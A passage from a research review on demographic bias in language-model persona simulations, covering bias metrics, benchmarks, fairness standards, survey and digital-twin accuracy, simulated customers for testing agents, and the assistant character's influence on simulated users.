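DIF = 100 × (1 − √bias).

A DIF score of 100 means that no group changed the number of correct answers. Llama 3.2 3B answered 302 problems correctly at baseline, and its counts for the groups differed from that by 33 on average. Its bias was therefore 0.11 and its DIF score was 66.8.

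Yin and Huang then replaced the group names with random strings and calculated the bias again. If any unfamiliar text in that position biases the model, the strings should produce as much bias as the names. In four of the eight models, the names produced significantly more bias than the strings. The table shows those four and, for comparison, Llama 3.1 70B.

| Model | Correct at baseline | Lowest group | Highest group | DIF | More bias than random strings? |
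|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 302 | 165 | 307 | 66.8 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 258 | 207 | 267 | 68.5 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 356 | 351 | 374 | 84.5 | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 597 | 584 | 599 | 91.6 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 602 | 590 | 606 | 91.8 | No |

The two 70B models have almost the same DIF score, but only one passed the check, so the score alone can't show whether the group names caused the differences. Chance is unlikely to explain all four positive results, since eight tests at a 5% threshold would produce fewer than one false positive on average.

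The score is a flawed measure of bias between groups because it compares each group with the baseline and ignores the direction of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B did better than its baseline with 17 of the 21 groups, and each improvement counted as bias. If every group gained the same 15 answers, the score would fall even though the model treated them all alike. The scores are also unstable when the models choose words with some randomness. Llama 3.2 3B scored from 53.5 to 76.9, depending on the amount of randomness.

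Random strings are also an imperfect control because they mean nothing. A model may respond to "Buddhist" simply because it is a real word that describes a person. Irrelevant but meaningful words, such as "tall" or "left-handed", would make a stricter comparison. Researchers could also use these words to test stories, by having the generator write biographies for "tall" and "left-handed" people and measuring the gap between them. Differences between demographic groups would then have to exceed that gap.

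### One trait hidden in a full profile

DIF makes the label obvious to the model. *AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) instead hides one trait in a profile with hundreds of other details and checks whether it affects what the model does. The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits.

To make a task, the team chooses a trait, such as a vegan diet, and an opposing value that would lead to a different choice. It samples a complete profile with the trait from a collection of a million synthetic people. It then writes an everyday errand that never mentions the trait. The vegan persona, for example, has to choose meals in one of four settings:

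- a questionnaire with three questions, each offering two plant-based dishes and two with meat
- a chat in which an assistant keeps suggesting animal products
- a restaurant website
- a desktop app for ordering food.

About 78% of the checks are fixed rules that a program applies to the chosen options or the final order. A model judges only the open-ended conversations. An agent that answers the questionnaire at random passes (1/2)³ = 12.5% of the time.

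Before accepting a task, the team searches everything the agent can see for hints about the trait. It also tests whether an agent could pass by following a simple habit, such as always choosing the first option. Human reviewers then look for subtler problems, including wrong answers that nobody would choose. They reviewed 3,882 candidate tasks and sent 1,957 back for changes at least once.

Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 84.7% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra 82.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which did not attempt the desktop tasks, had the lowest pass rate of the 20 models, at 50.5%. Results for one persona often varied between settings. The team ran 140 errands in all four settings, and GPT-6 Astra passed 80% to 89% of them in each setting but only 64.3% in all four. Across three complete runs of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, average scores had standard deviations of at most 2 points, but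 pairs of runs gave the same result on only 74% to 92% of individual tasks.

The results suggest that current models can use a single detail in a long profile. Zhou and colleagues found tiny effects, but they tested small base models on questions where an attribute might matter only slightly. Huang and colleagues tested much stronger models on tasks where the trait should determine the choice.

*AgentPersonaBench* can't show how much of the behaviour the trait caused, because the published scores include no runs with the trait removed or reversed. A model that chose plant-based meals for everybody would pass the vegan task. Other details in the profile may point to the same choice. Only 22 of the tasks concern demographic traits, so the benchmark provides little evidence about group labels. Huang and colleagues list shuffled personas and 2×2 designs as future work. Running each task again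 with only the trait reversed would let researchers estimate the trait's effect.

### A test plan

A study that separates the five explanations would need to combine these procedures:

1. Before running any model, choose the groups, the decisions and the main comparisons. Have people write the decisions, and include some for which human answers exist.
2. Have at least two generators write stories from each label without seeing the decisions. Add stories written without a label and accounts from real people, matched for length and relevance.
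3. Have readers guess the group from each story, and record how often they are right.
4. Have at least two simulators answer with each story under every label, with no label and with an irrelevant word such as "tall". Also run the labels without any story.
5. Repeat part of the experiment with names instead of labels, and part of it with the same income, religion and party stated for every group.
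6. Use several wordings. Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects measured with one wording were a poorer guide to another than fresh measurements, in all six pairs of models they tested.
7. Resample whole stories and decisions, correct for the number of comparisons, and repeat the significant results with new stories.

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, although more than one could appear:

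| Source of the skew | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The label | Answers change with the label while the story stays the same, and by more than with an irrelevant word |
| Model-written stories | The gap follows the stories when the labels are swapped, and its size depends on the generator |
| Facts the model fills in | The gap between labels without stories shrinks when the prompt states the same facts for every group |
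| The way identity is signalled | Labels and names produce different gaps even when the model recognises the group equally well from both |
| Too little real detail | Real accounts bring the gap closer to the human one than model-written stories of similar length and relevance |

If the gap follows the stories only when readers can guess the group, the simulator's own associations with the group are a likely cause.

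The study would also have to be large. In the 2×2 example, an 80% chance of detecting the 25-point difference between the stories would require fewer than 60 stories per group. The same chance of detecting the 4.5-point difference between the labels would require about 1,800 stories, each answered once under both labels, if the two answers to a story are otherwise unrelated. A small study could therefore find a clear effect of the story but miss a real effect of the label.

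## When a difference between simulated groups counts as bias

Swapping labels and stories can show where a gap between simulated groups comes from, but not whether the gap is a fault. In the flood study, GPT-4o's female personas evacuated more often than its male ones, as real women do. A simulation without that difference would mislead anyone planning for a flood.

A small gap isn't always a good sign either. GPT-3 showed significant implicit bias in only 2 of that study's 12 cases, far fewer than GPT-4o. But Li, Shirado and Das found that most GPT-3 personas acted alike regardless of group or situation, which means the model hardly used the personas.

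Most fairness tests for language models nevertheless treat any difference between groups as a fault. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 such tests and found that 32 reward a model for treating all groups alike. They wrote questions that a model gets wrong if it does so. In one, a shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, and the model has to choose which the shop may forbid, a baseball cap or a hijab. The right answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religion.

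They also distinguish questions about how the world is from questions about how it should be, and point out that many tests don't make clear which kind they use. Simulated surveys often have the same problem. If simulated women expect lower salaries than simulated men, the difference may accurately reflect an unfair world.

### Three standards

One standard is that a simulation should reproduce both the direction and the size of real differences between groups. Models sometimes get the direction right. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated responses predicted which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four demographic dimensions tested.

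The size of the difference is harder to get right, and a theory of human stereotypes suggests why. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) argues that people give too much weight to traits that are more common in one group than in the group they compare it with. The resulting belief has a "kernel of truth" but exaggerates the difference, particularly when the groups are similar. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) applies this theory to the political stereotypes of language models, and adds that some stereotypes have no kernel of truth because they began as propaganda or misinformation.

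Researchers often have no human data to check the size of a simulated gap against. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) used 60 survey questions in 12 countries to test whether disagreement among six simulator models could warn of a wrong estimate. For differences between two groups, the warning worked well, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it can't detect an error that all the simulators share. A shared error that affects both groups equally cancels out of the gap, but a shared stereotype affects them differently and distorts it. Agreement between GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen therefore doesn't show that the gaps in the atlas are real.

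Another standard is that a simulation should preserve the variety within each group. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* lists "insufficient individuation", or too little variety, as a distortion separate from stereotyping. Following each persona closely doesn't guarantee variety. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that the models most faithful to individual personas produced the most polarized populations.

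The remaining standard is that identity should affect a choice only where it is a legitimate reason for that choice. An accurate stereotype can still fail this standard. The philosopher Erin Beeghly, in *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?*, rejects the idea that stereotypes are wrong because they are false. Cardiff University's *The Multiple Ways to Criticise Stereotyping* (2018) describes a police officer who stops a Black driver over a broken headlight, feels that the driver is challenging his authority and starts to treat him as a criminal. Even accurate crime statistics would be irrelevant to that stop.

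*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) lists cases in which identity can matter. A question may be about having the identity, such as what it is like to be a woman in the technology industry. Identity may also be relevant to an opinion, such as one on immigration, or to a subjective judgement, such as whether a message is offensive. Race does not seem to fit any of these cases when the choice is whether to chat with other applicants before a job interview.

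Models don't reliably distinguish cases where a demographic trait is relevant from cases where it isn't. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) reports that speech models that adapted more to a speaker's gender on request also tended to stereotype more when gender was irrelevant.

### How the standards conflict

In the atlas, female personas were far more likely than male ones to set off the outside siren when a stranger tried the front door. Suppose a survey found that 55% of real women and 45% of real men would do so (the percentages are invented). A simulator that knows only each persona's sex could answer in three ways:

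| Rule for answering | Women using the siren | Men using the siren | Individuals predicted correctly | Real gap? | Real variety? | Sexes treated alike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likelier answer for each sex | 100% | 0% | 55% | No | No | No |
| The real rate for each sex | 55% | 45% | 50.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| One rate for everybody | 50% | 50% | 50% | No | Nearly | Yes |

No rule meets all three standards. The most stereotyped rule also predicts the most individuals correctly, so a developer who tuned the simulator for individual accuracy would produce a gap of 100 percentage points. Something similar may happen in practice. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports that demographic profiles raised average accuracy in five of seven models, but only by making the answers more alike.

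The choice between the other two rules depends on the purpose. Li, Shirado and Das argue that developers should reduce gaps that don't exist between the real groups, and decide whether to reduce other gaps based on the simulation's purpose and intended use. A researcher estimating how many sirens will sound needs the real rates, but a home-security assistant that chooses for its user should probably not base that choice on the user's sex.

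More information can remove the conflict. Suppose that 75% of people who live alone would use the siren and 25% of everyone else would, regardless of sex. If 60% of women and 40% of men live alone, exactly 55% of women and 45% of men would use it. A simulator given data on who lives alone can reproduce that gap without using sex. But the researcher has to know what causes the real difference, and nobody has studied that for most of the atlas's scenarios.

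### Which gaps people object to

Alexander and colleagues asked 500 US adults to judge 306 cases from the atlas in August and October 2026. Participants compared the cases two at a time and chose the one they thought deserved priority in a review of AI bias. They read in the instructions that AI characters had made the choices in the cases. Participants made 8,010 comparisons in total, and the 199 people in the August group also gave reasons for their answers.

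On pairs that the team showed repeatedly, participants chose the same case 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. However, agreement can be this weak even when a clear majority prefers one case. If 62% of people preferred the same case in each pair, two people chosen at random would agree only 0.62² + 0.38² = 52.9% of the time.

To combine the choices, the team used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case a priority score β and assumes that

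P(case i beats case j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

Seventy cases scored clearly above or below average, compared with about 17 when the team shuffled the choices at random. The group therefore had real shared priorities, although chance may explain some of the 70.

The size of the gap was only weakly related to these priorities. Three cases had the same demographic parity difference of 0.65, but the job interview ranked 1st, the stranger at the door 29th, and a choice of where to go first at a fishing tournament 278th. Larger gaps tended to receive higher priority only for political ideology, where the correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.04 for race and 0.06 for gender.

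The contrast between the correlations of 0.26 and 0.04 is uncertain, because with 102 cases per trait, a difference that large could easily arise by chance (p ≈ 0.11). The atlas also contains only cases with sizeable gaps, and participants knew that every gap was statistically significant. They might have paid more attention to the size of a gap if some gaps had been trivial.

Unanimity mattered more. Cases in which every member of some group made the same choice scored 0.36 higher, after the team adjusted for the size of the gap, the trait, the stakes and how common the situation was. Under the formula, such a case has about a 59% chance of ranking above an otherwise similar one. Higher stakes also raised a case's priority. Gender cases ranked lowest overall, even when a group was unanimous.

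### Judging a simulation by one's own stereotypes

The explanations suggest that participants considered whether the trait was a legitimate reason for the choice and whether the result matched their expectations of the group. The table shows how many of the 451 usable explanations fell into each combination of answers.

| | The gap fits expectations | The gap contradicts them, or there are none |
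|---|---|---|
| Identity is not a legitimate reason | Flagged as stereotyping (40) | Flagged as arbitrary (27) |
| Identity is a legitimate reason | Accepted as realistic (28) | Flagged as distorted (51) |

Participants could classify the same gap differently. One objected that the siren case made women look scared of anyone at the door, while another thought it fitted how women would behave. Participants mentioned racism or stereotyping in 21% of explanations about race but 5% of those about political ideology. If people accept that ideology can influence a choice but doubt that race should, they have more reason to care about the size of an ideological gap.

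Some participants judged realism by stereotypes. When male personas called caregivers more often than female ones, one participant rejected the result because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure". Another accepted a different gap because men are normally more "handsoff" with children. Participants rejected a gap for contradicting a stereotype in nine explanations and endorsed one for matching a stereotype in 13. These numbers are small, but people may also rely on stereotypes without writing them down.

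The non-binary personas preferred privacy in one scenario after another. Participants often found this believable, and some suggested sympathetic reasons, such as fear of discrimination. Yet such a consistent preference portrays a varied group as uniform.

### Why judged realism can't be the only check

Tuning a simulation until people find it realistic moves it towards what those people believe, so Alexander and colleagues advise against tuning on crowd judgements alone. Their audit doesn't prove that the participants were wrong, because the team had no data on what real people do in these situations. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, criticizes psychologists for often assuming, without checking those beliefs against reality, that a mental process such as categorization leads to inaccurate beliefs.

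In *The Parties in our Heads*, Ahler and Sood (2017) found that Americans thought 32% of Democrats were lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender, when the real figure was 6%, and that 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when the real figure was 2%. People with these beliefs would probably find an accurate simulation of either party unconvincing and prefer one that exaggerated these shares at least fivefold.

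Personas can also be both believable and stereotypical. In *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025), 54 people rated ten personas written by GPT-4o and ten written by human experts. They found the two sets equally believable but rated GPT-4o's as more stereotypical. Asking only about believability would not have revealed this difference.

*UXSim* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the best test of a simulated user's behaviour is whether an expert believes it. In its study, ten graduate students strongly preferred a simulated searcher that changed tactics after a bad result over a rigid, rule-based one. Their preference is good evidence about search tactics, which they knew well, but they weren't judging how women or conservatives behave.

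Even for search, realism is an incomplete test of a simulator. *SimEval-IR* (2026) measured realism by comparing simulated and real behaviour, such as how far down the results users click. The best of these measures explained at most 56% of the variation in how well simulators ranked search systems, and about 18% when the datasets were combined.

Some developers already train simulators to seem realistic to a judge. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge receives a real user's history and two replies, one real and one simulated, and rates which is more likely to be the human's. The simulator earns a reward when its reply passes as human. A limit on the reward keeps the simulator from gaining by seeming more human than the real person, but it can still gain by matching the judge's stereotypes. The user's history should reduce that risk because it gives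 the judge evidence besides group membership.

### What people notice that the numbers miss

People can still find problems that a standard measure doesn't capture. A demographic parity difference of 0.50 can mean 10 of 20 in one group and 20 of 20 in the other, or 5 of 20 and 15 of 20. Only the first case includes a unanimous group, and participants prioritized such cases without being told to look for them. A program can also count unanimous groups, but someone has to decide first that they matter.

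No measurement can settle whether race is a legitimate reason for a choice, so that standard needs human judgement, and it is difficult to decide whose judgement to use. In the audit, 54% of participants were white, 45% were liberal and 23% were conservative. Alexander and colleagues recommend including the communities that a simulation portrays and recording disagreements as well as rankings.

Members of a group aren't neutral judges of it, however. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (2025), people rated how well known stereotypes were on a scale of 1 to 5. They gave positive stereotypes about their own nationality an average of 4.27 and negative ones 3.51. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, a discussion of Beeghly's later book on stereotyping, also doubts that lived experience can settle such disputes, because people disagree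 about whose experience should count.

Alexander and colleagues suggest asking people whether they would want an agent to make decisions for them based on their race. This may help because it is more specific than asking only which case seems worst.

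## What hidden persona bias means for research with simulated users

Most people who run a simulation want to answer a real-world question, such as which voters distrust banks, which version of a contract clients will sign, or whether a shopping assistant is ready for customers. A skew does damage when it changes the answer, which can happen even when the overall result looks right.

### Opinion surveys

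In September 2026, Pew Research Center published a test of whether digital twins could stand in for the people who answer its polls. Smith (2026) reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

When errors are larger for one group than another, they also distort the gap between the two. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans support a measure, and a simulation is right about the Democrats but 15 points too low for the Republicans. The simulation will show a gap of 25 points instead of 10. If the two groups are the same size, the overall figure will be off by only 7.5 points, so a researcher who checks only the total will underestimate the problem. Smith found exaggerated gaps of this kind in the synthetic samples.

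Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, show how simulated answers can be accurate in total but inaccurate for groups. They gave four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B) lists of real people's demographic attributes, without any accompanying stories. The models answered 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, with respondents from 63 countries. When asked for the probability of each answer, the models produced totals on the US questions that came close to the real ones.

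The models did worse at predicting individuals. Chen and colleagues compared them with a lookup table that gives each person the most common answer among real people with similar demographics. On the US questions, the table was right 59% of the time, and the best model only matched it. On the World Values Survey, the table was right about 39% of the time, while the models were right between 17% and 28% of the time.

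The models also treated demographics as far too important. To measure this, the team calculated the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups / total variation.

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Among real people, the share with "a great deal" of confidence ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Anyone who relied on the simulation would have concluded that trust in banks depends heavily on political views.

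Chen and colleagues then asked what a marketing or policy team would do with such results. For each question and trait, they identified the group a team might target, which was the one with the largest share of answers at the high end of the scale. Sonnet 4.6's answers gave the wrong group in 50% of the US cases and 72% of the international ones. The gaps between groups in its answers were typically 2.3 times as wide as the real ones in the US survey and 2.5 times as wide in the international one.

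These figures probably overstate the problem, because the simulated samples were much smaller than the human ones. With about 100 simulated people per question, each political category would contain about 14, and each of them answered twice. Even a simulation that drew its answers at exactly the real rates would show an average gap of more than 20 points in confidence in banks, about twice the real gap of 11, and the wrong group would often appear most confident. But chance can't explain the worst cases, such as the question of whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people. Real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on that question, while the simulated groups differed by 74.

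### Errors in both directions

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten US and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health, crime and employment. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and compressed them on others, so researchers can't correct the simulations by shrinking every gap. The models also rarely reproduced which groups differed most, and on some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, they erased real differences.

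The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than the survey's overall average would have been. A researcher studying these groups would therefore have done better to assume that each one gave the average answer. The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. These are often the people a health or employment agency most needs to hear from.

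The type of persona can also change the direction of the error. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) compares simulated differences between countries with real ones. Two types of persona made countries too similar, and a third, built around culture, made them too different.

The same paper tested the measures themselves by moving the real answers from different countries towards one another in steps, until only 34.2% of the original divergence between countries was left. By the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, the altered answers had an error only 1.67% as large as a typical model's. A simulation could therefore lose about two-thirds of the differences between countries and still get an excellent score for matching each country's answers.

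### Digital twins in new studies

A digital twin should have fewer of these problems, because the model is given much more information about the person. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* describes the broadest test of this. The team invited people who had already answered more than 500 questions to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answered the same questions.

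| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| The person's answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| *Random answers, no model* | *0.629* | *0.001* |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, accuracy is 0.833. The correlation measures how well the twins reproduce differences between people on the same question.

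The full set of answers raised accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could easily be chance, but it clearly improved the correlation. In the paper's example of how this can happen, two people with the same demographics rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the demographics might both answer 3, while twins given the full persona might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off either way, but only the full personas put the two people in the right order. That could help a company decide whom to contact first, but it would not help anyone estimate how many people feel this way.

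Interviews helped Claude Opus 5.5 much more in the study by Park and colleagues than in *Funhouse Mirrors*. One likely reason is that the interviews in Park's study often contained the answers to the test questions, whereas *Funhouse Mirrors* used new studies on a wide range of subjects.

The twins' average also differed significantly from the human average in 105 of the 164 outcomes, typically by about a third of a standard deviation. By the paper's estimate, a survey of about ten people would have an error of similar size. Adding more twins wouldn't reduce the twins' error, because the model makes much the same error each time. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers in 154 outcomes.

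Newer models did not solve the problem. The team also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several versions of Gemini, including Gemini 3 Pro, but its best correlation, 0.232, came from GPT-4.1 with randomness turned off.

As in Ratto's study, the errors were uneven. Twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. A company that validated its twins on a panel of well-paid graduates would overestimate how well they represent everybody else.

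### Product tests

A pollster can often find an earlier survey to compare with a simulation, but a company with a new product usually can't. The research firm Nielsen Norman Group had one for *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (October 2026), because it had already asked 604 technology and design professionals what they would call a certain kind of work. It put the same question to 120 simulated professionals from a commercial platform called Synthetic Users. "UX" (user experience) was the dominant answer in both groups, but 84% of the simulated professionals used such terms, compared with about 70% of the real ones.

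The simulated professionals also gave far fewer distinct answers. Part of that difference comes from the sample sizes, because 120 people will usually give fewer distinct answers than 604. This result doesn't conflict with the exaggerated gaps that Chen and colleagues found, because a simulation can have both faults at once.

The platform wrote all the personas, including their ages, jobs and personalities, and sometimes reworded the question. Nielsen Norman Group therefore couldn't test whether different personas would have changed the result, or rule out that the rewording had affected it.

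*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 simulated studies for companies and other partners, including one in which personas reversed the result. A firm wanted to revise its engagement letter, the contract that new clients sign. One draft changed the liability terms, and another changed both the liability and payment terms. When GPT-5.6-Sol played clients with detailed personas, it accepted the draft with both changes 17.25 percentage points more often than the draft with one. Without personas, it accepted the draft with both changes 15.50 points less often, so the firm would have chosen a different contract depending on which simulation it ran.

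Zhu and colleagues caution that the personas may not have caused the whole reversal, because the team also assembled the two sets of prompts differently. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which also had personas, preferred the draft with both changes too. As with the atlas of everyday decisions, that agreement is weak evidence about real people if all the models received the same descriptions. No real clients judged the drafts, so nobody knows which ranking was right.

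In another of the 12 studies, personas with four medical specialisms reviewed the same patient record for a clinical trial and chose what to check first. The team measured the link between specialism and choice with Cramér's V, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 when the specialism determines the choice. It was 0.928 with persona descriptions and 0.063 without them. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that detailed personas matter, which is true, but a stereotype would also produce a value so close to 1. Real pharmacists presumably pay more attention to drug interactions than geneticists do, but it's unlikely that nearly all pharmacists would make the same choice.

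A team can't assume that removing personas from a simulation will make the effects smaller. Simulations with GPT-5.6-Sol compared two opening messages for a music and wellbeing app, one that asks how the user feels and one that stresses the science. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first message raised trust by 0.252 points with personas and 0.035 without them, but it raised the intention to start using the app by 0.272 points with personas and 0.351 without.

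### Simulated users that test AI agents

Developers also use simulated users to test AI agents before customers use them. In the retail part of τ-Bench, a widely used benchmark, a model plays a customer who wants to return or change an order. The agent passes if it makes the right changes to the shop's database and gives the customer the necessary information.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent passed 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who switched to the newer customer model might have mistaken the gain of nearly nine points for an improvement in the agent.

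The team then replaced the simulated customers with people from the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, which they defined by how often the agent had passed in five attempts with GPT-4o as the customer. With three tasks at each level, from 0% to 100%, the simulated success rate averaged 50% by design. To measure how far the human results were from the simulated ones, they calculated

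E = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated customers at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at that level.

| Human customers | Agent's success rate | E, in points |
|---|---|---|
| US, white, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| The same, aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
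| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The researchers had removed identity cues from the task instructions, so the simulated customer was not meant to represent any particular group. On average, the agent still did as well with white speakers of Standard American English as with the simulated customer, but about 11 points worse with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on the simulation would have missed this gap.

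The difference between the two US groups remained significant after the team controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Because the team recruited by race and dialect together, the study can't show whether dialect alone was responsible. The oldest Black group had only 22 people, so its figure is rough. The differences between countries were not significant.

One of the study's other conclusions is less secure. Seshadri and colleagues report that simulated customers underestimate the agent on the hardest tasks, since it passed 30.8% of them with US participants and none with the simulated customer. But those tasks were classed as hardest because the agent failed all five attempts with the simulated customer, and the zero comes from those same attempts. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so new attempts with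 the same simulated customer would probably have produced some passes. The comparison between dialects doesn't have this problem, because both groups did the same tasks and the team compared both with the same simulated figures.

### The assistant behind the persona

The simulated customers were also more polite than the human ones and asked more questions. No label or background story could have caused these differences. The view that models fill in missing facts comes closest to explaining them, but it doesn't explain why a model would assume the customer is polite.

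The assistant character is another possible source of skew, besides the five explanations. Companies train language models to be helpful, patient and well informed, and some of that character may remain when a model plays somebody else. It would then affect every persona, whatever the prompt said.

The digital twins showed several signs of this. Compared with the people they represented, they were more trusting of others, more accepting of algorithms in hiring and less likely to see targeted advertising as an invasion of privacy. They also had nearly perfect knowledge on questions with a correct answer.

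In Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, the researchers looked for the assistant character inside the model. They took 720 real conversations between people and chatbots and had models such as Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. Both reflections covered the same conversation, so most of the difference between them should come from the role. The team recorded the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, and averaged the differences:

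v = average over conversations of [h(user) − h(assistant)],

where h is the activation at the start of a reflection. The result, v, is a direction inside the model that points from the assistant role towards the user role.

Adding v to Qwen's activations while it wrote, which is called steering, made its requests shorter, more casual and less packed with information. Another model rated how much the requests resembled real users' messages on a scale from 1 to 5. Steering raised the average rating from 1.51 to as much as 3.76, and steering the opposite way lowered it to 1.05. The direction v also pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits the team measured, including being accommodating and cooperative, though only weakly.

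Steering was less successful at reproducing what users do. Real users often give up when a chatbot makes mistakes, so Jeong and colleagues had the model predict when people would leave 735 real conversations, each of which ended after eight exchanges. The strongest steering raised the share of users predicted to leave from 48.4% to 66.8%. But at every strength, the model predicted the right moment at most 5.9% of the time, which is worse than the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight exchanges at random. In simulated maths tutoring, steering also exaggerated the behaviour the persona was meant to show by 17.9 percentage points compared with real students, and it could override the individual profile. Steering every persona towards typical user behaviour can therefore make it a less accurate simulation of the particular person it represents.

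A more radical remedy is to use models that have never had assistant training. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that such pretrained models are better suited to playing people because they have learned only to continue text by many different authors. Let c be a conversation so far, u the next message and z everything about the speaker that the conversation leaves unstated. The probability of the next message is then

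p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

If c contains little information about the speaker, many values of z are plausible, so a good simulation should produce messages from many kinds of people. Assistant training instead teaches the model to use one consistent voice.

Kang and colleagues compared seven open models, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, before and after assistant training on five collections of conversations. The trained versions predicted their own messages very well and real people's messages much less well. The pretrained versions predicted both about equally well, as one would expect if a model writes the way people do, and their messages were more varied.

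Pretrained models have their own faults, such as drifting off topic or away from the speaker's goal. To limit these, the team had a pretrained model write several possible messages and an assistant-trained model choose one without changing it. This combination did best overall on accuracy and variety.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the trained models received only a short instruction to continue as the user, and a fuller persona might have helped them. The experiment measured only how realistic the messages were, so it didn't test whether differences between demographic groups were accurate. Pretrained models also learn stereotypes from their training text, as Sun and colleagues found with Llama 3 70B before its safety training.

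The assistant character could also distort the gaps between groups, because a model with an educated, moderate and patient character should best represent people who share those traits. The pattern of errors in the digital twins fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model trained mostly on text from educated people, so it isn't strong evidence for either explanation.

### What to publish

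Readers of a simulated study often can't tell whether any of these problems affected it. Most of the studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed didn't discuss how representative their personas were. Publishing the complete text that the simulator received is the most useful improvement and one of the easiest.

A summary such as "1,000 adults matched to the census" doesn't show whether a generator gave most of them degrees, or wrote their attitude to authority into their life stories. Researchers should therefore publish the personas, the instructions for writing them, the names of both models and whether the generator had seen the question. Pew's report lists its prompts and every variable in its profiles in appendices. A company that buys simulated users from a platform should ask for the same material, and should treat the results with more caution if the platform won't provide it.

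### What to vary

Researchers need many stories for each label, and can swap the labels between stories to measure how much the label itself contributes. The car-assistant study by Zhu and colleagues used a similar design, pairing each of 50 personas with a copy that differed only in whether the person volunteered their preferences or waited for the assistant to ask. When the task was to cancel a stop on a route, the assistant satisfied preferences 18 to 44 points more often for personas who volunteered them, depending on the model and the person's travel priorities. The team could attribute this difference to the one trait it had changed.

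Researchers should also repeat part of the study with other cues and wordings, because a result that holds for only one prompt layout is probably an effect of that layout. Chen and colleagues found that reversing the order of the answer options changed about 10% of the Claude models' answers on the US questions. Rewriting the list of attributes as a sentence changed about 9%, while rerunning the same prompt changed only 1% to 3%.

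Using several simulator models is better than using one, and a study should report the range of results across them. The largest model isn't necessarily the best, since Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did.

### What to check against people

A comparison with human answers has to cover each group that the study draws conclusions about. The number of people it takes depends on how precise the answer needs to be. For two groups of n people whose answers split about evenly, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

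1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n + 0.5 × 0.5 / n).

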